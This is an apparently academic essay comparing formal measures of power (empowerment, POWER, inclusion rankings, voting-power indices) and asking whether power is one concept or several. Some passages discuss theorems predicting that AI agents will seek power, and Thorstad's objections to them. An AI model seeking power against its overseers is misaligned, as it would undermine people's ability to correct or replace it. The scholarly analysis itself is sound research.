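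Tarsney mentions the last measure as a natural candidate for a complete ranking. Here it ranks the two yards equally, as POWER does with uniform rewards. Squaring the rewards makes good outcomes rarer and ranks the boost yard higher, while taking square roots makes them more common and ranks the veto yard higher. All these distributions treat the tracks alike, so neutrality between outcomes is not enough to determine a weighting of goals. It leaves open how many outcomes an agent is likely to find acceptable.

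Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived from first principles must either leave some pairs of situations unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. A defender of a complete measure can accept the failure to predict. For example, someone who wants to know how much people can still do may not care whether the measure predicts the choices of random agents.

The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Its feasible set would then include every other feasible set. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a slight change in the feasible set changes expected utility only slightly.

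Suppose four levers each work 99 times in 100 and otherwise send the wagon to one of the other three tracks at random. The operator can then produce any distribution that gives each track at least a 1 in 300 chance. These include every distribution available in the boost yard but not all those in the veto yard, where a lever can rule out a track completely, so inclusion still doesn't rank these levers against the veto yard. But with utilities between 0 and 1, no agent would lose more than 1/300 by switching from the veto yard to these levers, and an agent who values only one track would gain 0.66.

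If future AI agents have a realistic chance of gaining that much power, the prediction depends little on their unknown goals, unless seeking power requires large sacrifices or they already expect good outcomes without it. If they live among many others who are about as powerful, as people do, Tarsney expects the prediction to be much less informative.

### What a complete ranking adds

The second layer of Oberman's definition assigns numbers to feasible sets, using any rule that never gives a set a lower number than one of its subsets. When one set contains another, all such rules rank the larger set higher, except when they tie the two, as empowerment does when it doesn't count a new lever. When neither set contains the other, the rules can disagree, so each needs something besides inclusion to rank the pair.

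Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power. It should need no probability distribution over goals, it should reflect how much an agent can steer events rather than how lucky it is, its zero and maximum should have a clear meaning, and the difference between two values should represent a meaningful loss. Oberman rejects POWER because it fails the first two. It needs a distribution over rewards, and it gives a high score to an agent in a state that gives it a lot of reward whatever it does. Empowerment meets those two conditions but fails the last, since we cannot tell from a loss of two bits what a person can still attain by their own standards. Inclusion meets every condition that can be stated for it, but it does not give a number.

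Oberman gets a number from the value the person can still secure, as measured by their original goal. This needs no distribution over goals, but only because it puts all the weight on one goal. It also counts luck as power again, since a person whose goal comes about whatever they do gets the highest possible score.

Economists have worked out when a complete ranking must involve weights on goals. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an option from it later. Suppose that adding options never makes a menu worse, and that if some options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after other options have joined it. Then the person ranks menus as if uncertain about their future tastes:

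value of a menu = Σ (utility of the best option on the menu under taste s)

where the sum runs over a list of possible tastes s. Even counting has this form. For three tracks, one can use three tastes, each of which gives one track a utility of 1 and the others 0. The sum is then the number of tracks on the menu. But one can also use the six ways of giving the tracks utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The average best utility is then 1 for one track, 5/3 for two and 2 for three, so the ranking is the same. A ranking of menus without chance therefore doesn't reveal which goals it weights.

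Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, resolved much of this ambiguity by letting menus contain options that depend on chance. For example, a menu might offer track 1 for sure or a coin toss between tracks 2 and 3. Adding a coin toss between tracks 1 and 2 is worthless under the three single-track tastes. Under the six orderings, it helps someone who likes track 2 best and track 3 least, so the average rises from 1.50 to 1.58.

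The main condition proposed for rankings is that they respect mixing. In an even mixture of two yards, a coin toss decides which yard's levers work, and the operator chooses a lever in each yard before the toss. A ranking respects mixing if, whenever one yard ranks above another, it still does so after we mix both with the same third yard in the same proportions. The reasoning is that the third yard contributes equally to both mixtures, so only the difference between the original two should matter.

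A complete and continuous ranking that respects mixing, never ranks a larger menu lower and does not tie everything must then have the form

value of a menu = Σ weight(u) × (best expected utility on the menu under u)

where no weight is negative, and the sum may become an integral over infinitely many utility functions u. The 2001 proof had a gap, but Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space: A Corrigendum*, showed that a ranking that never punishes larger menus needs no extra condition. The argument has three main steps.

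1. Describe each menu by the best expected utility it offers under every utility function. Two menus with the same description have the same feasible set, so they rank equally.
2. Mixing two menus averages their descriptions, because the best plan for the mixture combines the best choice from each menu.
3. A complete and continuous ranking that respects such averages must add up the entries of the description with fixed weights. Since better entries never lower the value, no weight is negative.

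POWER explicitly has this form. Any other measure that meets the conditions also weights goals, whether or not its designer mentions them. But the weights need not be beliefs about which goals an agent has. Doubling a utility function and halving its weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking cannot separate how likely a goal is from how much is at stake in it. In *Preference For Flexibility And Freedom Of Choice In A Savage Framework*, Nehring relates a sum of this kind to freedom of choice, using the attributes that options can have.

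The theorem does not apply to empowerment, because empowerment does not respect mixing. In two of the yards, the lever fails half the time, to the siding in one and to a random track in the other. Each yard is an even mix of a sure choice and a situation in which the operator has no influence, and therefore zero empowerment. A ranking that respected mixing would rank the two yards equally, but their empowerment is 0.50 and 0.19 bits respectively. Rescaling the bits cannot fix this, because the condition concerns only the order.

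Dekel and colleagues also correct a theorem that uses a weaker condition. If adding options to a menu raises its rank or leaves it unchanged, the same must hold after both the original and the enlarged menu are mixed with a third. A menu's rank then depends on the best attainable utilities for some set of goals, and it rises whenever any of these utilities does. Individual power with ζ = 2 and single tracks as goals meets this condition but not the stronger one. A wagon sure to end on track 3 and one sure to end on track 4 both score 0 bits, but after each is mixed evenly with track 3, they score 0 and −1.

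Empowerment fails even the weaker condition. Suppose one lever leads to track 1 and another to track 2, and the operator gets a third that leads to track 2 or 3 with equal probability. Empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.17. But if half of all pulls fail and send the wagon to track 3, empowerment is 0.5 bits with or without the third lever. So there is no set of goals for which empowerment depends only on how attainable the goals are and rises whenever one of them becomes more attainable. Empowerment can be defended on the grounds that none of the five requirements covers mixing, but it then avoids weights on goals by ignoring some gains in what the agent can attain, and it still depends on which outcomes the observer can tell apart.

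### The dispute over weighting goals

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes the use of such weightings to predict that AI systems will seek power. Turner and colleagues count how many permutations of an agent's rewards favour keeping options open. Thorstad replies that the agent acts on the goals and uncertainty it already has, so permutations of them do not affect its behaviour. The count matters only if designers could easily have given the agent the permuted goals instead, which needs an argument because designers choose rewards with some judgment. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would count against helping, but that gives no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to hurt her.

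Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the same counting argument most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would enter, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Perhaps a sophisticated agent would instead treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then one can no longer count states to show that it would avoid shutdown. This is the same problem with copies of an option as in the coloured-bus example.

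One reply is that training might produce the variety of goals that the counting assumes. Thorstad reports that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated in 2022 that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, and that most of these goals would favour seeking power. Thorstad answers that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved.

Tarsney's theorem is more general, since it does not depend on discounted rewards or on one particular distribution, but Tarsney claims less for it and does not argue that real AI systems will have goals that are anything like random. For plain inclusion, the proof doesn't use symmetry. If designers make benign goals far more likely but rule nothing out, an agent still never does worse with the larger feasible set, and for some goals it does better. The designers can change how often the extra options matter, which may be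 very seldom. The Dreamland example counts only against orderings that rely on relabeling. It doesn't count against inclusion, because Dreamland's states are different from the states outside, so neither feasible set includes the other.

Oberman gives up the weighting, so he cannot claim that most goals lead to seeking power. His argument instead concerns an AI system that pursues one specific reward. This avoids Thorstad's objection, but each conclusion holds only for the reward in question.

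A symmetric weighting may still be a good summary of what someone can do. A person can average over goals to compare two prisons without believing that anyone draws prisoners' goals at random. The choice of weighting is also often harmless. If one feasible set includes a relabeled copy of another, every symmetric weighting gives the first at least as high an average. The choice matters for pairs like the veto and boost yards, and when someone splits outcomes unevenly. One could report only the rankings on which several symmetric weightings agree, but that would again leave some pairs unranked.

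### Living with the gaps

Inclusion ranks a smaller share of pairs as the description contains more outcomes. With four outcomes and no randomness, there are 15 possible menus, and inclusion ranks 50 of the 105 pairs. With ten outcomes it ranks 11 percent of pairs, and with twenty only 0.6 percent. Real choices are not a random sample of these pairs, and some important ones, such as whether to keep a way of undoing a decision, may come close to pure inclusion. But a government choosing between two policies that each close off something different will usually get no ranking from inclusion.

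An alarm that sounds when people have lost too much power also needs a threshold. One can set a threshold without numbers by listing what people must always be able to do, such as replace the operators of an AI system, and checking whether their feasible set still includes everything on the list. This requires no weights, but someone has to write the list, and the check doesn't distinguish people who narrowly fail on one item from people who have lost nearly everything.

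Another option is to scale every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and measure the largest loss for any goal. This figure is zero exactly when people can still bring about everything they could before, and it needs no average over goals. For the veto and boost yards it is 1/6 in either direction, so it doesn't rank them, but it does show how much could be lost. It would be far too sensitive to use as an alarm. If the yard lamp broke, the figure would rise to 1, because an operator who cared only about having the lamp on would lose everything. Someone would have to decide which goals to leave out to prevent such alarms.

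## The case that there are several concepts of power

Someone who leaves some pairs of situations unranked still assumes there is one kind of power to rank. Another view is that the measures conflict because they describe different things: influence over what happens, the ability to attain goals, and what one can secure against other people. A requirement that suits one of these may not suit another, in which case there is no reason to expect a single measure to meet every requirement.

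### From attaining goals to having influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how the ability to attain goals is related to influence. What they call goal revelation is the average information, in bits, that events give an observer about which of N equally likely goals a person is pursuing. It lies between a floor, which rises with individual power, and a ceiling, which is empowerment:

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information that the person's actions carry ≤ empowerment

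1. Empowerment is the most information that any behaviour could carry from actions to events, so the person's actual behaviour cannot carry more.
2. The goal affects events only through the person's actions, so events reveal no more about the goal than about the actions.
3. If no course of events attains two goals, the observer can simply guess the goal that the person attained. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, and a standard result, Fano's inequality, converts a rate of correct guesses into a minimum amount of information.

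The average rate of success is at least 2^I / N, where I is individual power. The table gives this lower bound for ζ = 1. In the yards, the goals are tracks 1 and 2. The last four rows are examples from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, in which someone swaps an interface's controls or a robot offers either switches or help.

| Situation | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping lever | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
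| Lever that fails half the time, to a random track | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Lever that fails half the time, to a siding | 0 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Interface that works nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.90 bits | 0.90 bits |
| The same interface with its controls swapped | 0 bits | 0.90 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Seven switches that affect no goal, three steps | 0 bits | 0 bits | 9 bits |
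| Help with any of four goals, three steps | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3.70 bits |

The two yards where the lever fails half the time rank in opposite orders by floor and by empowerment. In the yard with the siding, the floor is zero because the operator reaches each goal only half the time, and an observer choosing between two goals could guess right that often without looking.

With the robot's help, the person can attain one of four goals at any of three steps, or do nothing throughout, which makes 13 possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits. Adding more switches and steps increases the switches' lead without limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude from the swapped controls that no amount of goal revelation guarantees any attainment.

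Influence and the ability to attain many goals are not the same quantity on different scales, because being able to attain many goals guarantees influence, but having influence does not guarantee the ability to attain any.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found an average of 0.59 bits of empowerment, 0.50 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.27 bits in their 50,000 random one-step situations. An observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about which of the five goals a person has and ends with 1.82 bits. Chance in the outcomes accounts for 1.69 of the remaining bits, and pairs of goals that call for the same action account for 0.14.

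Each environment was a group of fifty situations. Within an environment, the mean rank correlation was 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 between goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same situation highest in 57.8 percent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 percent, compared with 2 percent expected by chance. Disagreements about the top situation were usually small, since the situation with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

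Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that this experiment favours agreement between the measures, because every outcome is a goal and nobody swaps the controls. The correlations alone cannot show how many concepts there are; one also has to know what each measure is for. Two bad thermometers can disagree about the same temperature, and height and weight are closely correlated although they are different quantities.

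### Influence and prizes in voting

Researchers on voting power have already debated whether there is more than one concept of power. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) maintain that the field had confused power as influence, which is a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes, with power as a share of a prize, which is what a voter can expect to receive when the winners divide a fixed sum. They take the Banzhaf value to measure influence and the Shapley value to be an attempt to measure the expected share.

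Power as influence and power as a share of a prize assume different behaviour. When only influence matters, people vote on the merits of a proposal, its passage affects everyone, and the ballot can be secret. Dividing a prize requires bargaining and binding agreements, and votes must be open so that people know who has earned a share.

Felsenthal and Machover use the distinction to answer an objection by Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis. The rescaled Banzhaf values of four Mediterranean governments in the European Union's Council of Ministers added up to 0.322, but the four would have a value of only 0.247 if they voted as a bloc. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever form a bloc if they lost power by it. That would be a good question if power meant a share of a prize. For influence, the unscaled values matter, and they rise from a sum of 0.325 for the separate governments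 to 0.355 for the bloc. Even that sum has no clear meaning, because it adds the probabilities of events that can happen together. A requirement that merging should not reduce power is therefore reasonable for shares of a prize but has little force for influence.

Machover's *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* compares two committees of seven, one that needs a unanimous vote to pass a proposal and one that needs a simple majority.

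| What one wants to know | Unanimity | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| How often one's vote decides (Banzhaf) | 1/64 | 5/16 |
| One's share of a prize (Shapley) | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| What one can secure against all the others | rejection | nothing |

Under unanimity, a member's vote is decisive only when the other six all vote yes. Under majority rule, it is decisive whenever the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 of 64 cases. The shares are equal by symmetry, but Machover denies that they can be used to compare committees, because the voting rules do not fix the size of the prize. He adds that a voter who expects to disagree with the others will prefer unanimity. Such a voter cares about the last row, where the two rules rank in the opposite order from the first row.

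Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, try to find one measure that meets all reasonable requirements. They argue that influence is more than casting the deciding vote. When three people vote unanimously under majority rule, no single vote decides the result, yet all three voters helped to bring it about. The Recursive Measure gives partial credit in such cases. It imagines each winning voter switching sides in turn and averages the credit a given voter would then get. In the unanimous vote, a given voter would be decisive in two of the three imagined cases and on the losing side in the third, so they get 2/3. Averaged over all eight ways three people can vote, the measure is also 2/3 for each voter, compared with a Banzhaf value of 1/2.

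Abizadeh and Vetta call the search for axioms that single out one measure a failure, because nobody has independently justified a complete list. They use requirements only to exclude bad measures, and choose among the rest using an account of what voting power is. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022), they test three measures against five requirements about voters with a veto. The Banzhaf value fails four, the Shapley value fails two, and the Recursive Measure passes them all.

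This is a success for a single measure, but only as a measure of influence. For the committees of seven, it gives 0.15 under unanimity and 0.57 under majority rule, ranking the two rules in the same order as the Banzhaf value does. Neither figure measures the share of a prize a voter can expect. The result does show that some conflicts between a measure and its requirements come from a poor formula and disappear when someone finds a better one.

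A player can also expect a large share without having any influence over the outcome. Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, describe two selfish players who divide a cake. With probability 0.9, the first player gets all of it and the game ends. Otherwise, the second player proposes to keep the whole cake, and the first accepts. The first player's expected share is 0.9. But the result would be the same even if the first player preferred to give the cake away, so Görlach and Motz assign that player a bargaining power of zero.

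### Power to, power over and power despite others

Political scientists noticed early that formal definitions of power were measuring different things. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), defined power as a relation between people. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. The amount is a difference between two probabilities:

amount of power = P(B responds, if A acts) − P(B responds, if A does not act)

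If a student has a 99 percent chance of reading a book under threat of failing the course, and a 1 percent chance otherwise, Dahl puts the teacher's power at 0.98, the difference between the two. He saw no satisfying way to combine this figure with the number of people affected and the range of things they can be made to do. He thought one must decide how to compare different kinds of response before one can say whether a teacher who brings ten students to a Friday examination has more power than a police force that stops half the illegal parking on a street. He also raised the suspicion that power is "many Things", and expected a variety of limited theories, each with a definition that suited its purpose.

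Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions of power, including Dahl's, and found at least four distinct meanings. Suppose three people have equal chances of determining an outcome and no influence over one another. The Shapley value gives each of them a third, but Dahl's formula gives zero for every pair. More power in one sense can even mean less in another, because people may unite against someone who is able to punish them. Riker doubted that a more general formula would remove such contradictions.

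The two sides of this contrast are usually called "power to" and "power over". *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) describes two views of social power. On one, all social power is power over others. On the other, the core notion is power to bring about outcomes, and power over others is a case of it. The formulas for a railway yard all measure "power to", since an operator alone in a yard has power over nobody.

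This does not by itself require a second concept. In *Partners and Patients*, Kolodny (2023) summarises Abizadeh's proposal as a four-place relation in which an agent has the power to bring about a type of outcome, with the help of some agents and despite others. Similarly, *Conversation analysis and power* reports Pansardi's view that power to and power over are aspects of one more general concept. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* adopts Amy Allen's division into power over, power to and power with, which ties each to its own theoretical task but treats them as facets that presuppose one another.

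Filling in the place for opponents can change a measurement a great deal. Suppose a second operator sees which lever the first has pulled and can then swap the points, so that the wagon goes to the other track. If the second operator does nothing, the first has a sure choice between two tracks. If the second operator is hostile, the first can secure neither. One can calculate this by replacing each capability with a guaranteed one:

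guaranteed C(g) = max over own actions of [ min over others' responses of the chance of attaining g ]

Both capabilities then drop from 1 to 0. But if the second operator always swaps the points, the first only has to notice and pull the opposite lever. Riker similarly points out that when people spitefully do the reverse of what they are told, anyone who knows about the spite can exploit it. Learning could therefore turn the influence of the person with swapped controls into attainment, but it would not help the person with seven useless switches.

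The philosopher Peter Morriss drew a related distinction between ability and ableness. A trained operator in an empty yard has the ability to sort wagons but not the ableness, because there are no wagons there. Measures that assume perfect skill describe only what the situation allows. Measures that include a model of actual behaviour come closer to ableness, which depends on both the person and the situation.

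Steven Lukes, a political theorist, argued that power can also work by shaping what people want, so that no open conflict occurs. This is a reason not to measure people's power by how well they can attain their current goals, because teaching them to want less would then raise their measured power. A fixed list of candidate goals avoids the problem unless the same influence has shaped the list. *Power and Luck* (2012) considers whether people with different ethical views could share one analysis of who has power. Agreement is harder because they must also decide which differences between outcomes matter, so people who accept the same formula may still reject each other's lists of goals.

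### When a conflict points to several concepts

None of these distinctions follows from the proofs that requirements conflict. A proof of conflict shows only that no measure meets all the requirements in every case it covers. Arrow's theorem has this form too, and people do not usually conclude from it that there are several concepts of social preference. They usually weaken one of its assumptions instead. To conclude that a conflict reveals several concepts, one needs to show more:

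- Some measure meets each group of requirements.
- Each group serves a purpose of its own, and that purpose explains why the requirements belong together.
- The split explains why people's judgements differ, so that much of the disagreement should disappear once they say which purpose they have in mind.

The first condition is easy to meet. If a set of requirements is inconsistent but dropping any one of them makes it consistent, it always contains several consistent groups. Kleinberg's three requirements on clustering are an example, and it would be odd to infer from them that there are three concepts of a cluster. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions.

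Voting power meets all three. The Banzhaf and Shapley values each satisfy a consistent set of axioms. Influence is useful to someone designing a voting rule for a council, and shares are useful to someone negotiating over ministries. The distinction also explains why the fall from 0.322 to 0.247 looked like a paradox to people thinking of shares but not to people thinking of influence.

One also has to distinguish a new concept from a new setting of an old one. A reasonable rule is that a difference is just a setting if the same requirements remain appropriate for every value. If changing the value makes a requirement inappropriate, the two values probably belong to different concepts.

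### Which conflicts pass

The conflict over the unrelated coin, which turns a sure choice into a choice between two coin tosses, best supports the case for several concepts of power. Someone who wants to know how visible an agent's actions are in the world should rank the two choices equally, as empowerment does. The requirements behind that ranking suit the ways people use such measures, including giving a robot an objective when it has no task and estimating how much a signal reveals. Someone who wants to know what a person can attain should rank the sure choice higher when each track is a goal, as individual power does with ζ = 2. That ranking suits efforts to protect what people can do for themselves.

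The split also explains the two judgements. People who consider the coin tosses equal to the sure choice are thinking about the operator's effect on events, and those who consider them worse are thinking about an operator who wants a particular track. It is also natural to use "power" to mean being able to put a wagon where one wants it, which is presumably why Heitzig and Potham cite Lukes when they call the attainment of goals a key aspect of power. By this test, influence and attainment are two concepts.

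Dividing power into influence and attainment does not resolve the conflict over the wagon's doors, which arises for both. The proof of the conflict uses only menus without chance, where empowerment and individual power give the same ranking as long as every outcome is a goal. Anyone measuring influence must still decide whether the position of the doors counts as an effect, and anyone measuring attainment must decide whether it counts as a goal. One could say that each list of outcomes defines its own concept of power, but then there would be as many concepts as lists. Dahl's approach is simpler, since he treats the range of responses as something one must state whenever one attributes power to someone.

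Rankings that change with the time horizon seem to reflect a difference in setting rather than in the concept of power. An operator with two near tracks has more power over the next step, while an operator with eight distant tracks has more power over three steps. At each deadline, it is still reasonable to require that more options count for more, that all tracks count alike, and that unreliable levers count against an operator. Only the deadline changes, much as a person's wealth changes from year to year while the meaning of wealth stays the same.

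A measure that accounts for people's mistakes is a harder case. A hurried operator may have less individual power with 20 buttons than with 10, even though the panel offers more. If monotonicity applies to the panel, the measurements of the panel and the operator follow different rules, and Morriss's distinction would mark a difference between concepts. If monotonicity applies instead to what this operator can bring about, adding buttons does not violate it, and skill works like a setting. The second reading seems better because it keeps one requirement for both kinds of operator and attributes the lower score to a loss the operator would notice.

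What one can secure against others may be a guaranteed capability or a share of a fixed prize. A guaranteed capability still behaves like the ability to attain goals, in that giving an operator another lever cannot lower what the operator can guarantee, provided the others gain no new responses. Other people's behaviour is then a parameter that can range from helpful to hostile. With shares of a fixed prize, one player's gain must be another's loss, and if every player gains the same new options, all the shares may stay the same. Monotonicity is therefore the wrong requirement for shares. The right one is full division, which has no obvious application to guaranteed capabilities such as those of an operator in a railway yard.

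### One concept after all, or poor measures

The best mathematical argument for a single concept is that formulas for different kinds of power are often special cases of one formula. Napel and Widgrén present a unified approach to voting power that includes the established indices as special cases. Görlach and Motz obtain the Shapley and Banzhaf values from their measure of bargaining power by changing the distribution of preferences.

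In a committee of seven, if the other six members vote yes or no by separate fair coin tosses, a member's vote decides the outcome with probability 1/64 under unanimity and 5/16 under majority rule. Suppose instead that all members have the same probability p of voting yes, and that p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of deciding the outcome is then the average of p⁶ under unanimity and of 20p³(1 − p)³ under majority rule. Both averages are 1/7, which is each member's Shapley value. So the Shapley value also measures influence among voters who think alike.

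Empowerment and individual power are connected in a similar way. Sibson's mutual information, a generalisation of Shannon's, contains a number α above 1. Its largest value over an operator's possible behaviours is

max over p(a) of (α / (α − 1)) log₂ Σ [ Σ p(a) p(o | a)^α ]^(1/α)

where the inner sum runs over actions and the outer one over outcomes. As α approaches 1, this becomes empowerment. As α grows without limit, it becomes individual power at ζ = 1 for a perfectly skilled operator with single outcomes as goals. One can then raise ζ. The two yards with a lever that fails half the time change places along the way.

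| Setting | Failure to a siding | Failure to a random track |
|---|---|---|
| α close to 1 (empowerment) | 0.50 bits | 0.19 bits |
| α = 2 | 0.54 bits | 0.32 bits |
| α without limit (individual power, ζ = 1) | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | −0.42 bits | 0.17 bits |

A common formula is weak evidence for a common concept, though a defender of one concept can argue from it that these are degrees of a single quantity, and that a user only has to choose how much to penalise unreliable control. The average and the largest number in a list are also two settings of one formula, yet average income and the highest income measure different things. The coin tosses tie with the sure choice at every α when ζ is 1, and rank below it for every ζ above 1. Raising ζ from 1 to any higher value makes a difference in kind, because it changes which requirements the measure meets. Raising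 it further, for example from 2 to 3, changes only how strongly the measure favours reliability.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication offers another way to keep one concept. It replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one, which is judged by its exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity as well as its similarity to the original. A biologist can define fish to exclude whales, even if everyday usage includes them, without misunderstanding the word. On this view, a good exact concept of power may contradict some ordinary judgements, and if requirements conflict, one has only to choose which judgements to give up. Someone could decide, for example, that power means the ability to attain goals and that empowerment is a useful quantity with a misleading name.

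This is a sensible way to write a definition, but it does not favour one definition over two. Carnap held that the word "probability" covered two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that each needed its own explication. His method requires clarifying which concept is meant before making it exact. If people use "power" for both influence and attainment, and both replacements are fruitful, keeping two is as consistent with his method as keeping one.

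A sceptic may object that distinguishing several concepts of power protects bad measures. Whenever a formula fails a requirement, its defenders can say that it measures another kind of power, to which the requirement does not apply. Machover's two tests limit this defence. A measure must rest on a coherent notion that one can state before writing the formula, and its mathematical behaviour must be reasonable for that notion.

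Machover uses both tests to reject Manfred Holler's Public Good Index. The index assumes that winning a vote produces a benefit that can be shared without loss, but that only members of a coalition that needs all its members to win may enjoy it. Machover sees no reason why the winners would exclude anyone, and he also finds the index's mathematical behaviour wrong. He concludes that the index mixes influence and shares and does not measure a third kind of power.

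Empowerment passes the first of these tests because it rests on a clear notion, the most that the results of an agent's actions can reveal about those actions. It has trouble with the second. A new lever can double an operator's best chance of sending a wagon to track 3 without raising empowerment. Someone who cares about influence over what happens should count that lever too, so a separate concept of influence does not excuse the failure. Individual power has a similar fault as a measure of attainment. It treats goals as either attained or missed, so it does not rise when an operator gets a better chance of a second-best track. Giving goals degrees of success would fix this without another concept of power.
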